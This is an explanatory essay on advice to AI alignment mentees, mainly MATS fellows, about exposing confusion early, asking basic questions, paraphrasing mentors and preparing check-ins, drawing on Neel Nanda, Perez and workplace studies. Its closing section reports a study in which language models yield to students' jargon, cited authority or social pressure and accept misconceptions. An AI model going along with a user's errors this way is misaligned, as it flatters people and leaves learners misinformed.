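# Exposing confusion and asking basic questions: advice to mentees in AI alignment research

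## The advice and the mentoring programme it comes from

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. The field is young, much of its working knowledge is not in any textbook, and newcomers commonly learn it by doing a project under an experienced researcher, their mentor. One piece of advice to these newcomers is to surface their confusion, which means telling someone who may be able to help, such as the mentor, exactly what they do not understand. They should do this early and plainly, and not hide their confusion to look competent. Often it takes the form of a basic or "dumb" question, one the asker fears they should already be able to answer.

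Suppose a mentor suggests in a weekly meeting that a new researcher check a result with activation patching. The researcher has seen the term but can't define it, and nods instead of asking, which would take half a minute. They guess that it means switching off part of a neural network to see what breaks, and run a week of experiments based on that guess. Activation patching actually means copying internal activity from the network's run on one input into its run on another, to find which parts carry the difference between the two. At the next meeting, the mentor sees from the first chart that the experiments address a different question.

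The example is invented, but similar delays do happen. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, an account of three months in the MATS mentoring programme, Kane (2026) recalls weekly progress meetings at which it sometimes became clear that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. This is evidence that late feedback can waste work, though Kane does not say that hidden ignorance was to blame.

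### MATS in 2026

MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs new researchers in AI alignment, security and governance with experienced mentors. Its participants are called fellows, or scholars in older material. According to MATS, the summer 2026 cohort was its largest to that point, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The main phase is full-time, lasts 10 to 12 weeks and takes place mostly in Berkeley, with a smaller group in London. Each fellow works on a research project, traditionally submits a research plan midway, and presents results at a closing symposium.

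The programme's length varies because MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. The autumn 2026 cohort ran for ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4, and the next, from January to April 2027, runs for twelve again. In its call for the January cohort, MATS counts 631 alumni.

After the main phase, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS (2026) reports that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, and that roughly 80% of those who apply are accepted. The extension makes up about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme. Acceptance depends partly on the mentor's endorsement, which gives fellows some reason to look competent in front of the person best placed to help them.

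Mentors are not MATS employees. Most of them do research elsewhere, and Kane describes MATS as something like a broker between two independent parties. In Kane's experience, a mentor was unavailable by default but had patches of free time to answer questions on Slack, and there was one fixed project update a week. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus written messages. Meeting time varies a good deal between streams, the groups of fellows and mentors working on a shared research agenda. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, two or three hours a week is not uncommon. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability, holds a one-hour group meeting and fairly often adds unscheduled conversations.

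An hour with a mentor is a small part of the forty hours a week that MATS normally requires of a fellow. A fellow who leaves Monday's meeting with a wrong guess uncorrected can spend a working week on it before the next scheduled chance to catch it. Fellows can also turn to the rest of their cohort and to research managers, who are MATS staff supporting them with planning, obstacles and communication with the mentor.

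### Neel Nanda's stream

Much of the advice on how to use a mentor's time comes from Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which tries to explain what AI models do by examining their internal workings. Nanda has mentored unusually many MATS fellows, about 60 so far by MATS's count, and has written at length about how to do research and how to learn it.

His stream has a longer selection process than most. For the cohort of January to March 2026, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to send him a write-up. About 32 of them entered a paid, five-week online exploration phase, which began with three weeks of part-time, largely self-directed preparation and ended with a two-week, full-time research sprint in pairs. Based mainly on the sprints, Nanda planned to admit about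 8 people to the twelve-week research phase in Berkeley, where each pair would write a paper.

Each pair had a 90-minute check-in with him every week and some support on Slack. Over twelve weeks, that comes to 18 hours of meetings per pair, compared with around 480 hours of work by each member.

The summer 2026 cohort followed the same plan. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives the same approximate numbers, 32 and then 8, with five weeks online from February 2 and twelve weeks in person from June 1.

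Nanda argues that a supervisor can contribute in an hour and a half by supplying research taste, the judgement that guides open-ended decisions such as which problem to choose or which experiment to run next. The fellows do the crucial daily work of writing code and running experiments. Taste takes a long time to acquire because the feedback is slow and poor, and a researcher may learn only after months that a problem was a bad choice. But an experienced person can look at three possible directions and say within minutes which seems most promising. A short meeting can therefore redirect a great deal of work while the fellows develop their own taste.

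Nanda describes several forms of this help. A supervisor can help with strategy, such as by recognising a dead end and pressing the fellows to leave it. A supervisor can also help with experimental design by finding the experiment that would settle a hypothesis, thinking of other explanations for a result, and judging when the evidence is strong enough. Supervisors also know the literature, so they can point to a paper or a standard technique before the fellows spend weeks reinventing it. Nanda adds that some people simply benefit from a light-touch manager who offers accountability, clarity and some reassurance. In his guide for newcomers to the field, he recalls being surprised, when he started supervising, by how much difference a weekly check-in could make. He also writes there that a supervisor can point out skills the newcomer had not realised were skills.

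Nanda does not say so, but nearly all of this seems to depend on what the fellows reveal. If a fellow misunderstands an experiment and summarises it confidently, even a supervisor with good judgement will base their advice on a wrong description of it.

Nanda also shares feedback from former fellows on his mentoring style. They told him that he is good at finding flaws and generating ideas and is invested in their projects, but that he expects independence and is sometimes blunt. A nervous newcomer could take this as a reason to keep quiet.

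### What they say about confusion

Neither Nanda nor MATS seems to have explicitly told fellows to bring basic questions to their mentors, or to have turned the advice into a slogan such as "ask dumb questions", but Nanda has made related points. He counts knowing when to ask for help, and having people to ask, among the habits of a productive researcher. In *Mini Blog Post 5*, a short piece on learning from conversations, he describes a habit of asking for an example whenever something feels confused in his head. He also said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, that good questions can signal competence. However, he was talking about emails to researchers one has never met, and he meant questions that show close engagement with the recipient's work. His remark therefore doesn't show that basic questions, such as what a common term means, impress people.

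The most explicit warning against nodding along is in *Things that make me enjoy giving career advice*, an essay about one-off conversations with people who want to work on AI safety. It describes mentees who nod along to things that did not quite make sense, "because you don't want to say you're confused", and treats this as a mistake. The essay attributes the habit partly to kindness, since mentees want the mentor to feel useful, but the mentor ends up feeling useful without being useful. The author would rather hear that the pace is wrong, that the mentee already knows all this, or even that the mentee is unconvinced and cannot say why. A single career conversation is different from twelve weeks of joint research, and no one's extension depends on it, but in both cases the mentor adjusts to the mentee's signals, and nodding along while confused gives a false signal.

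"Confusion" here covers several conditions that need different responses. The sources do not compare these conditions directly, but distinguishing them makes the advice much easier to apply.

One kind of confusion is not knowing something that other people know, such as the definition of activation patching, the existence of an earlier paper, or the fact that another team is already running the same experiment. The task is then to find the person or tool that can give the answer with the least effort. Nanda urges newcomers to use AI chatbots heavily for background knowledge, including by keeping one open while reading a paper and asking it about each point of confusion. Some answers can only come from other people. Kane would have pursued two dead ends, both good ideas that others had already taken up, and found this out only through casual talk with other fellows at dinner. An early participant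 writes in *My advice for incoming SERI MATS scholars* (SERI MATS is the programme's former name) that getting to know people at the start helps later, because one then knows who might be able to answer a particular question.

Misunderstanding what the mentor said is a different problem, and harder to notice. Someone who lacks a definition can usually tell, but someone who has misunderstood an instruction feels nothing unusual and goes off to carry it out. Reference works won't help, because the missing fact is what the mentor meant. The fellow in the opening example had both problems. A chatbot could have supplied the definition, but only the mentor could have said which comparison was worth making and why. *Things that make me enjoy giving career advice* says, with fairly high confidence, that a listener will misunderstand some details of anything its author says. On that view, misunderstanding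 is normal in mentoring conversations and should be checked for routinely (by paraphrasing, for instance), whether or not anyone feels lost.

Mentees also don't know things that nobody knows yet, and finding these out is the reason for doing research. Nanda divides a project into four stages. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, they gather information and try to work out which questions to ask. In understanding, they have a specific hypothesis to test, and in distillation, they turn the findings into something they can communicate. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck early because they are in the exploration stage but believe they are in the understanding stage. They think they should have a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step, and they feel bad about having neither. Nanda considers this entirely normal, and estimates that working out what is happening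 and what the plan should be often takes more than half of a project.

Exploration still has a goal in his account, which is to gain as much information as possible per unit of time. For small practice projects, he advises changing the approach after two hours without learning anything, and says it is fine to move to another problem after two or three failed approaches. For longer projects, he raises the limits to about five hours before trying something else and two days before seriously considering a new direction.

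A fellow who mistakes the normal uncertainty of exploration for a personal failing may hide it, and so lose the mentor's judgement where it is most valuable, in choosing what to try next. A fellow who mistakes a gap in their own background for that normal uncertainty may spend days exploring a question that a colleague could have answered in a short conversation. Fellows cannot always tell which situation they are in, and they can reasonably ask a mentor whether the answer is known or the question is still open.

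### What mentors said about the 2022 cohorts

The nearest thing to direct testimony from MATS mentors on this subject is a set of interviews that is now several years old. Akash, a contractor for the programme writing in a personal capacity, asked seven current or former mentors open questions about the summer and autumn cohorts of 2022, including which fellows had stood out and what the others had lacked.

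The mentors mentioned technical ability, specifically experience with machine learning and language models, and strong, concrete ideas about AI safety. But they also talked a great deal about how fellows behaved when stuck. They said many fellows did not know what to do and wasted a lot of time trying to work things out alone. The most promising ones read around the problem, emailed people, and found other fellows or researchers in Berkeley who could help, which also saved the mentors time. The mentors praised fellows for getting help from whoever could give it, and much of that help came from people other than the mentors.

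Some mentors felt that their limited hours would have gone further if fellows had been better at briefly explaining in meetings what they had done and where they were stuck. Mentors also wanted fellows to be more persistent, since fellows often lost heart when one or two directions didn't work out.

Junior people gave Akash a different account of what they were missing, tending to say that they were not smart enough, were not geniuses, or had no PhD. The mentors had described habits that Akash judged at least somewhat open to change. Someone who believes they lack intelligence has good reason to avoid asking a question that might confirm it.

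This evidence doesn't establish that asking for help improves fellows' work. The sample was only seven people, Akash doesn't say how many mentors named each quality, and nobody compared the later work of fellows who asked for help with that of fellows who did not. The mentors judged who was "promising" by their own impressions. Able people may also be better at finding help, so asking may be a sign of ability as much as a cause of progress. Akash, a former doctoral student in clinical psychology, wondered whether leading questions had prompted the answers on social skills, motivation and mental health, but reported that mentors often raised these among their first three points even when the question was very open. The cohort that followed these interviews already had a scholar support team, and in 2026 research managers meet most fellows every week, so a fellow may no longer be able to stay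 stuck unnoticed for as long as the 2022 complaints suggest.

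## The case for exposing confusion early, and its costs

The argument below for exposing confusion early has four premises, reconstructed from what Nanda, MATS and others write about mentoring. Neither Nanda nor MATS sets it out in full.

1. A mentor can correct only the misunderstandings they can see.
2. The mentee can reveal a misunderstanding more cheaply than the mentor can discover it.
3. An uncorrected misunderstanding usually costs more the longer work rests on it.
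4. Any loss of standing from asking is smaller than that cost.

If all four claims hold, a mentee who notices they are confused should say so at the next opportunity. But each claim has exceptions, and the one about standing is by far the hardest to establish.

### What silence costs

A mentor cannot deliberately correct a confusion they have no sign of, so a fellow who stays quiet is relying on luck or on the next set of results. The mentor may happen to clear up the confusion by warning every new pair about a common error or by giving everyone the same papers to read. Otherwise, it may show up in the work, as it did when the fellow who had guessed at the meaning of activation patching produced a chart that revealed the guess a week too late.

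A mentee can tell a mentor about a known gap in one sentence, but a mentor who isn't told takes much longer to find it. In an essay on being willing to look stupid, the engineer Dan Luu writes that he has needed up to six weeks to convince some interns and junior colleagues that they may ask questions. Until then, he has to keep asking how things are going in case they are stuck, which he observes many mentors do not do. Six weeks is half of a twelve-week MATS phase, and a mentor who meets fellows once a week has about six chances to ask in that time.

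When a mentee has misunderstood an instruction without noticing, the mentor is better placed to spot the error because they know what the instruction meant. But they can do so only if the mentee says what they are about to do and why. Exposing confusion early therefore has to include describing plans, even those that seem perfectly clear.

A misunderstanding tends to take more work to fix with each stage that builds on it. A fellow writes code that depends on it, uses the code to produce a result, and perhaps bases a research plan on the result. When the mistake is discovered, the fellow has to redo all of these. A partner's work may come to depend on it too. Still, many misunderstandings never matter because the project doesn't depend on them, and others are discovered as soon as a program fails to run.

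Mentees can also learn something by waiting to ask, which is a good reason to struggle with a problem for an hour but a poor reason to struggle for a week. In a survey of 500 professionals reported in *Behavioral Insights Into Knowledge Work* (Friess, 2025), 84% had at some point solved a problem alone although they knew that asking would be quicker. Of those, 56% gave learning and skill development as a typical reason.

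### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a fellow asks a basic question in a meeting with a mentor and another fellow. A five-minute answer takes up 15 person-minutes. Suppose also that by staying silent the fellow would risk wasting a 40-hour week, or 2,400 minutes. Asking is worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.6% chance (15 divided by 2,400) of preventing that loss. If the mentor's time counts ten times as much as a fellow's, the total rises to the equivalent of 60 fellow-minutes (50 for the mentor and 10 for the two fellows), and the threshold becomes 2.5%.

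The thresholds are so low that the time spent on the question hardly matters. The assumptions about how soon the fellow would have caught the mistake alone and how much they mind looking foolish matter more.

| Assumptions | Cost of asking | Loss at risk | Asking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's time counts equally | 15 minutes | 40 hours | 0.6% |
| Mentor's time counts tenfold | 1 hour | 40 hours | 2.5% |
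| Mentor's time counts tenfold, and the fellow would catch the mistake alone after half a day | 1 hour | 4 hours | 25% |
| Mentor's time counts tenfold, and the fellow would give up half a day's work to avoid looking foolish | 5 hours | 40 hours | 12.5% |

The calculation leaves out whatever the three of them would otherwise have discussed. Five minutes is an eighteenth of one of Nanda's 90-minute check-ins, and if the question displaces a discussion of whether the whole project is a dead end, 15 person-minutes is far too low an estimate of the harm. Fellows will also find it hard to estimate the chance of a loss, because they need some of the knowledge they lack to judge how much a gap matters.

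### Asking the person who assesses you

Mentors also assess their mentees. Nanda admits people to his research phase largely on their sprint results. MATS considers a mentor's endorsement when deciding on extensions, along with a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones, such as the research plan, in which reviewers do not know whose work they are reading. Fellows who are new to the field also want a good reference for their next job.

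Asking affects these judgements differently. The sprint and the blind review are mainly about the work, so a question that keeps a week of experiments from being wasted should help. An endorsement or a reference depends more on the mentor's impression of the person, so a basic question could hurt. But staying silent may only postpone the damage, because the mentor may later discover both that a week of experiments rested on a term the fellow couldn't define and that the fellow hid the gap.

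Only the person who asks a question risks losing standing, while their partner, the mentor and the project share the benefit. A fellow worried about a reference may therefore think a question isn't worth asking, even when it would clearly help the project.

Asking questions has hurt Luu's own reputation. At college, a friend told him that a group of students, who were barely passing themselves, thought he was really dumb because of his questions. Luu thinks this happened because a true claim often has an obvious but wrong justification, a less obvious objection, and a subtle justification that survives the objection. He would see that the obvious justification failed and ask about it, which sounded stupid to anyone who still believed it. If he is right, some people think less of an asker because they understand the subject less well than the asker does, and a mentor who knows the subtle justification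 should recognise that the question is good.

That defence doesn't cover every basic question. Luu also asks what words mean, and such questions don't suggest any hidden insight. He argues that they are still worth asking because each one brings a small benefit and the benefits compound. He has seen junior engineers learn slowly because they were too afraid of looking stupid to ask, and some of them lost their jobs. He has also noticed that people with a very deep understanding often ask naive-sounding questions. This is one engineer's experience, and the causation may partly run the other way, since people can safely ask naive questions when nobody doubts their ability.

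Luu thinks asking basic questions hurts people most in job interviews. He fails interviews fairly often, though he isn't sure that his questions are the reason. At a large company, the interviewer will probably never work with the candidate, so they gain nothing from what the candidate learns by asking.

A first email to a researcher is more like a job interview than a check-in. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda advises senders to assume that the reader is busy and may stop at any point. He often replies if it takes him less than a minute, but has a high bar for anything longer, so he wants people to start with the most impressive things about themselves. A question helps if it is reasonable and one he doesn't normally get, or if it proposes a good way to extend a paper. For technical questions, he suggests writing to someone more junior, such as a paper's first author, who is more likely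 to have time.

The reader of such an email must decide from a few lines whether to give the sender any time. A question about a common term would waste those lines, since the sender could just as well look it up. In a weekly check-in, the mentor has already chosen the fellow and set aside the time, and has a growing body of work to judge them by, so one basic question is a small part of the evidence. The answer also matters to the mentor, because the fellow is about to spend a week acting on it. Nanda's exploration phase falls in between, since participants are there to learn but are still competing for places.

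### Does asking make people look less competent?

The best-known evidence on this is Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer's *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice* (2015). They ran five experiments with about 1,500 participants in total (Quartz, *Asking for advice at work makes you seem smart, not stupid*). In one, they told 170 participants that the study was about instant messaging and performance, and that each of them had an anonymous partner in the room. The partner was actually simulated (Florida Tech, *Seek Advice!*).

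Scientific American's *Asking Advice Makes a Good Impression* describes an experiment in which participants completed a brainteaser and then received a message from a partner. The message either asked for advice or only expressed the hope that the task had gone well. Those asked for advice rated their partner as more competent and said they would be more likely to seek that partner's advice on a similar task.

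People did not seem to expect this. *Seeking Advice in the Workplace* (Rowsey, 2022) describes another of the experiments, in which participants sought advice when their pay depended on their results but held back when it depended on how competent they seemed.

Brooks and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to flattery: a request for advice implies that the adviser is worth consulting, and advisers think well of people who recognize this. Consistent with this explanation, asking raised ratings more when the task was difficult, when the seeker asked the rater personally rather than someone else, and when the adviser was an expert. Government Executive (2015) reported that advisers who knew nothing about the topic thought the seeker less competent.

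A fellow asking a mentor meets two of these conditions, since the mentor is an expert and the fellow asks in person. Basic questions don't meet the condition about difficulty. Brooks told the magazine Entrepreneur that even asking about easy topics had not lowered ratings, but she suspected that asking about incredibly easy ones would, and that how often people asked also mattered.

Basic questions also flatter the mentor less. A fellow who asks which of two experiments to run has already thought of both and wants the mentor's judgement, whereas any colleague could explain what activation patching is. The 2015 results therefore suggest, at most, that an occasional easy question does little harm to a mentee's reputation, not that it helps. Even the weaker claim is an extrapolation from short exchanges between strangers.

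A dispute over Francesca Gino's other work is another reason to want independent evidence. In June 2023, Harvard University placed her on leave and sought the retraction of four other articles she had co-written, over concerns about data tampering. She denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Bazerman, Minson and colleagues explain in *About 'Many Co-Authors'* that six of her co-authors, including Schweitzer, then set up the Many Co-Authors project to collect information about the data behind all her joint papers. The project publishes this information without vetting it. The dispute does not show that anything was wrong with the advice experiments.

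### Later and contrary findings

The closest later test is in Friess's dissertation, from work with Lea Heursen and Marina Chugunova. They gave 1,800 professionals a ten-question general knowledge quiz and offered them automated advice that made the questions easier without solving them. Another 721 people with management experience estimated how well the quiz-takers had done without help, and higher estimates earned the quiz-takers larger bonuses.

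When the manager could not see whether participants took advice, 64% took it, compared with 54% when the manager could see. Managers who saw that someone had taken advice lowered their estimate of that person by only 0.06 of a standard deviation on average (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.22 to a rise of 0.10). So some participants gave up useful help to avoid a penalty that was small or absent. In *Reputational Concerns and Advice-Seeking at Work*, Heursen, Friess and Chugunova later combined this experiment with a second, for 3,469 participants in total, and concluded that the fear of this penalty was unwarranted in their setting but hard to correct.

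These managers read only a short profile in which the person had taken advice. They never heard a question, and nobody had to stop work to answer one. A mentor hears exactly what the fellow doesn't know, and may learn much more about the fellow from that.

Rowsey's experiments are closer to that situation. He showed several hundred people an email in which Mark, three months into a job, asks a colleague for help merging two datasets. On a seven-point scale of competence, readers gave Mark 4.39 on average if he had already made a fair effort and 4.05 if he had made little. They gave him 4.33 if the task was difficult and 4.11 if it was easy. What he said about his background mattered more. He scored 4.47 when he mentioned high marks in training and college courses in coding, but 3.97 when he admitted barely passing the training tests.

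Mark asks for help in every version, so the experiment can't show whether he would have done better to keep quiet. It does suggest that admitting to a weak background makes a person look somewhat worse, at least to outside observers who know nothing else about them. Rowsey also asked a separate group how long someone should try before asking for help, and the most common answers were about 30 minutes for an easy task and 75 minutes for a difficult one. By that standard, a fellow can try for long enough and still ask the same day.

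Rowsey found that readers were harsher on Stack Overflow, a public website for programming questions. In an analysis of 87,751 questions, those that included the asker's own code did better, and those whose top comment linked to another page on the site did worse. Rowsey took such a link as a sign that someone had already asked and answered the question. Stack Overflow's readers are unpaid strangers with a searchable archive of answers, so they have less reason to be patient than a mentor does.

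The purpose of the request matters too. *Asking how to fish vs. asking for fish*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, distinguishes asking others to solve a problem from asking for help in learning to solve it. In a field study and three experiments with written scenarios, people who wanted others to solve the problem seemed less competent to their coworkers, which lowered their performance ratings. Asking in order to learn improved ratings by making the askers more confident in their own competence. It did not change how competent their coworkers thought they were, according to the University of Illinois. A fellow who asks how activation patching works is clearly asking in order to learn, while one who asks the mentor to choose every next experiment is closer to handing over the problem.

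Some people do lose standing by asking. Rosette, Mueller and Lebel (2015) found in *Are male leaders penalized for seeking help?* that male leaders seemed less competent when they asked for help. In one of their experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Leadership Style That Can Make Men Look Inferior*, a female leader got the same rating whether or not she asked. People may expect leaders to know the answer already, whereas fellows have joined a programme to be trained. The penalty could still apply to fellows who arrive with a strong record and feel that everyone expects them to know the basics.

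None of these later studies repeats the 2015 experiments exactly, and none involves research mentors. For a fellow who already has a regular weekly meeting, the standing lost by asking one honest basic question probably matters much less than a wasted week. The case for asking is weaker during selection, when the assessor has little else to judge by, and weaker still for someone who keeps asking things they could easily have looked up.

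### Asking too little and asking too much

Encouragement to ask more questions is useful to a fellow who hides confusion for days, but harmful to one who already asks about everything. Eighteen five-minute questions would fill a 90-minute check-in and leave no time for the mentor to advise on where the project should go. A fellow who brings the mentor every small decision also gets little practice in making decisions. Such a fellow would do better to try alone for half an hour, then ask a colleague or a language model, and bring the mentor only what is still unclear.

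A fellow who asks too little should raise a question even when it seems too small for the meeting. For this fellow, planning to look something up later is a warning sign, because they may do several days of work that depends on the answer before they look it up.

People are not good at telling which group they belong to. Luu expected most of his readers to think they were already very willing to look stupid. He says he meets someone who obviously thinks he is an idiot about once a week, and few of those readers could say the same. A fellow can judge better by looking at recent weeks than by relying on self-image. They can count the days that an earlier question would have saved, and the questions they asked that a few minutes' reading would have answered. The mentor can help with the second count but not the first, because only the fellow knows which questions they never asked.

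## Asking basic questions in and between meetings

### Turning confusion into a question

A mentee who has decided to ask a question may still only be able to say that they are lost. In *Asking good questions is hard (but worth it)*, the programmer Julia Evans writes that she sometimes has to concentrate for about ten minutes to get from "what? I don't get it?" to a coherent question.

Suppose the fellow who nodded at "activation patching" has now looked it up, but still can't follow the mentor's plan. They can begin by writing down what they do understand, which is that the model gives the right answer to one prompt, and a small change to the prompt changes the answer. The plan is to copy activity from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, and see which layers restore the original answer. In *How to ask good questions*, Evans recommends starting with a statement like this because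 it makes errors easy to correct. Someone once began a question to her by describing a chain of recursive DNS servers, the machines that look up internet addresses. She could say at once that there is only one such server.

The fellow then goes through the explanation in order and stops at the first step they can't justify. They understand how the copying works, but not why the mentor wants to copy in that direction. Later steps may be unclear only because they depend on this one. Naming the step also keeps the mentor from starting too far back. Evans recalls in *Asking questions is a superpower* that when she told people she knew nothing about statistics, some explained basic probability, which she already knew. She wanted some basic survival analysis.

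Next, the fellow guesses that copying from the first run shows which layers are enough to restore the answer, while copying the other way shows which layers the model needs. The mentor can then say yes or no, and will probably add something. Evans (2021), in *How to get useful answers to your questions*, likes yes-or-no questions because people can answer them quickly, rarely go off on a tangent, and usually elaborate anyway. She once asked the developers of rkt, a program for running software in isolated containers, why it stored files differently from its rival Docker. She described how she thought each program worked and guessed that rkt used more disk space to run faster. She learned from the reply about a feature of rkt's file format that she had missed, and so could not have asked about directly.

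Finally, the fellow says what depends on the answer. In *Post 40*, an essay on asking for help, Nanda advises people to outline their main uncertainties and the important decisions they face. The fellow's message could read: "I understand that we copy activity from the original run into the altered one, layer by layer. I don't see why we copy in that direction. Is it to find which layers are enough to restore the answer, rather than which ones the model needs? My code copies in the other direction, so I'd have to rewrite it before tonight's run." A mentor who knows about tonight's run can answer in two lines, or reply that the direction hardly matters at this stage.

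Evans sometimes answers her own question while writing down what she understands. If a reply misses the point, she asks a narrower question or asks what an unfamiliar word in the reply means. When an answer surprises her, she may ask for a minute to think.

A mentee who can't do any of this should still speak up. Nanda writes that when he is too confused to form a concrete question, he can often learn the most by vaguely pointing out whatever seemed off. He suggests saying, "I am surprised you said that, can you elaborate?"

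### Predicting the answer and paraphrasing it

Nanda also recommends predicting what the mentor will say. Before each meeting, the mentee writes down their questions, the answer they expect to each, and why they expect it. They then compare the mentor's answers with their predictions and look into any differences. If they expected the mentor to choose experiment A and the mentor chooses B, they should ask what made B look better. The reason may be a rule of thumb or a paper that the mentee didn't know. Mentees can also privately rate project ideas out of ten before seeing the mentor's ratings.

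This gives the mentee much faster feedback on their research taste than waiting to see how projects turn out. Nanda compares the mentor's answers to the labelled examples used to train a neural network. Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who has supervised MATS fellows, similarly writes in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) that the main thing in learning from a mentor is to build a strong mental model of what they would say.

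Predictions are useful for basic questions too. A mentee who writes down a confident answer and then hears a different one from their mentor has found a misunderstanding they didn't know they had. Without the written prediction, they could easily believe they had thought the same all along. Mentors can also be wrong, and a mentee who learns only to reproduce a mentor's judgements will reproduce the mistakes. Asking for the mentor's reasons gives the mentee something to check.

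Nanda's other technique is for mentees to repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask what is missing. He considers this one of his most effective tactics for learning from people, and notes that correcting a misunderstanding is much easier than communicating clearly in the first place.

Paraphrasing can catch a misunderstanding that the mentee hasn't noticed. A mentee has to know roughly where the gap is to ask a question about it, but when they paraphrase, they only have to say what they believe, including the parts they feel sure of. The mentor can then compare that with what the mentor meant. A mentor who asks "does that make sense?" gets much less information because, as Evans points out, people sometimes say yes while still confused.

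The mentee's summary has to use different words from the mentor's. If the mentee just repeats "check it with activation patching", the mentor won't notice if they have misunderstood the term. The mentee should also say what they will do next, because two people can agree on a summary and still picture different experiments.

Repeatedly asking for reasons can feel adversarial, particularly to a new collaborator. *Common advice 3*, an essay on asking "why" one more time than usual, suggests explaining that the questions are meant to check one's own understanding.

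### An invented example: what a probe shows

In this invented exchange, a fellow is studying whether a language model keeps track of which statements are true. They have built a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, that separates true statements from false ones with 95% accuracy. The fellow concludes that the model uses this information when it answers questions, and plans to spend the week training a probe on every layer to find where the model uses it most.

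At the check-in, the mentor says the result looks solid and the next step is to find out what the model does with the information. The fellow takes this as approval of the plan and has no questions, but paraphrases the mentor out of habit: "So the probe shows that the model relies on whether a statement is true, and it relies on that most at the layer where the probe is most accurate. I'll train a probe for each layer. What am I missing?"

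"The probe shows that the information is there and that your classifier can read it, but the model might never use it," the mentor says. The fellow asks why a model would carry information it doesn't use. The mentor explains that some of it may be a by-product of other processing. The probe may also have learned something that correlates with truth in this dataset, such as how common a phrase is. To test whether the model uses the information, the fellow has to change it and see whether the model's answers change.

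The fellow tries again. "So I take the direction the probe found, push the activations along it until the probe classifies a false statement as true, and see if the model's answers change too?" The mentor agrees, but asks the fellow to also push equally hard in some random directions, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model.

The fellow now plans an intervention with a control instead of a week of probes. The probes would have shown where a classifier can most easily read the information, not where the model uses it. Nanda describes a real case where such a control was needed. A method for removing knowledge from a model seemed to depend on a meaningful direction in its activations, but later work found that a random direction worked just as well.

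Even if the answers stay the same in the new experiment, the model may still use the information in a form that the probe's direction doesn't capture.

### Preparing for a check-in

The mentor in the example needed only a minute to spot the error, but a fellow can easily use up a meeting before the mentor has heard enough to spot one. Albright (2026), in *A few of my favorite things*, a collection of advice for PhD students, recommends trying to write the problem in a few sentences beforehand. If students can't explain it that briefly, describing it may take most of the meeting and leave little time to solve it. The mentors of the 2022 cohorts made a similar complaint.

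Perez asks junior collaborators for a short written update after each full day of work, covering what they did last, what they plan to do next, and anything blocking them, including doubts. He doesn't always reply, but skimming the updates helps him notice when someone is doing unnecessary work or is more stuck than he had thought. A mentor who reads these updates may catch a wrong assumption after a day instead of a week. Perez also asks for the full context of an experiment, because one or two missing details can make the results impossible to interpret, and he may not see the clarification for another twelve hours or more.

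For the meeting, Perez wants concrete results, a list of questions, and proposed next steps in order of priority. He argues that even an unsure mentee should propose steps, because other people can rank a list more easily than produce one. Preparing the agenda can take as little as five or ten minutes. He suggests raising the most important points first, because people tend to spend too long on whatever comes up early. A confused mentee should therefore start with their main uncertainty, even if they have a more impressive result to show.

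Benjamin (2021), in *How to have productive meetings with busy mentors*, advises graduate students to start with basic information that the mentor already knows, since a busy mentor may have forgotten it. This also gives the mentor a chance to notice a wrong assumption. Similarly, James Chua and John Hughes, both former MATS fellows, suggest in *Tips On Empirical Research Slides* that the first slide recap the main points of the last meeting, so the mentor can catch any that the fellow misunderstood.

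Chua and Hughes also put their prompts and error bars on the slides because they want people to criticise the experiment. Their conclusions might be wrong, so they supply the "raw ingredients" too. In the probe example, showing ten true and ten false statements might reveal that the true ones were all shorter, which a chart of accuracy would not.

Chua spent one or two days preparing slides at first, and later about half a day. He thinks this was worth the time, partly because he noticed missing controls while making them. One reader replied that crummy slides are fine and that nobody should spend an hour to save an audience five minutes. The reader seems right about basic questions, which need only a rough page with the question at the top and a few raw examples.

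Kane's mentors from January to March 2026 were Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. Every Thursday, Kane and a teammate had just under an hour to present the week's experiments, discuss the results and plan the next week. Kane recommends replying quickly to a mentor's Slack messages between meetings, because a message probably means the mentor has some free time. A fellow who already has a question written down can ask it then.

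Kane mildly regrets not keeping a log of mistakes. Kane repeated some errors in setting up experiments, despite being sure each time that they wouldn't recur, and had to rerun experiments that were otherwise sound. A log of answered questions would also help fellows avoid asking a mentor the same thing twice.

Perez lets collaborators book extra calls with him and says they basically never book too many. He lists "quickly and shamelessly asking for help" when progress is slow among the habits of his strongest collaborators. This is only one mentor's view. He also values people who can choose good next steps on their own between weekly meetings.

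### What to ask elsewhere first

Language models can answer many of a new fellow's questions about definitions, standard methods and error messages. In his guide for newcomers, last updated in September 2025, Nanda suggests giving a model a review article, explaining a technique such as activation patching to it, and asking for feedback until the explanation is right. He thought models often beat novices but struggled to beat experts. When reading papers, he often didn't check the best models' answers. He expected this part of the guide to go out of date fast, and stronger models have since replaced the ones he recommended.

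More recent research suggests that a particular danger for novices is that a model may go along with their mistakes. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, built 360 tests around common misconceptions in six subjects. In each test, a simulated student pressed the model to accept a misconception by using advanced jargon that didn't apply, by citing an authority such as their notes, or by asking the model not to tell them they were wrong. GPT-5.2 gave way more often to authority and social pressure than to jargon, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was quite vulnerable to jargon. Newer models may do better, but a fellow who tells a model "my mentor says the probe shows that the model uses this" is applying the same kind of pressure, and may have misunderstood the mentor.

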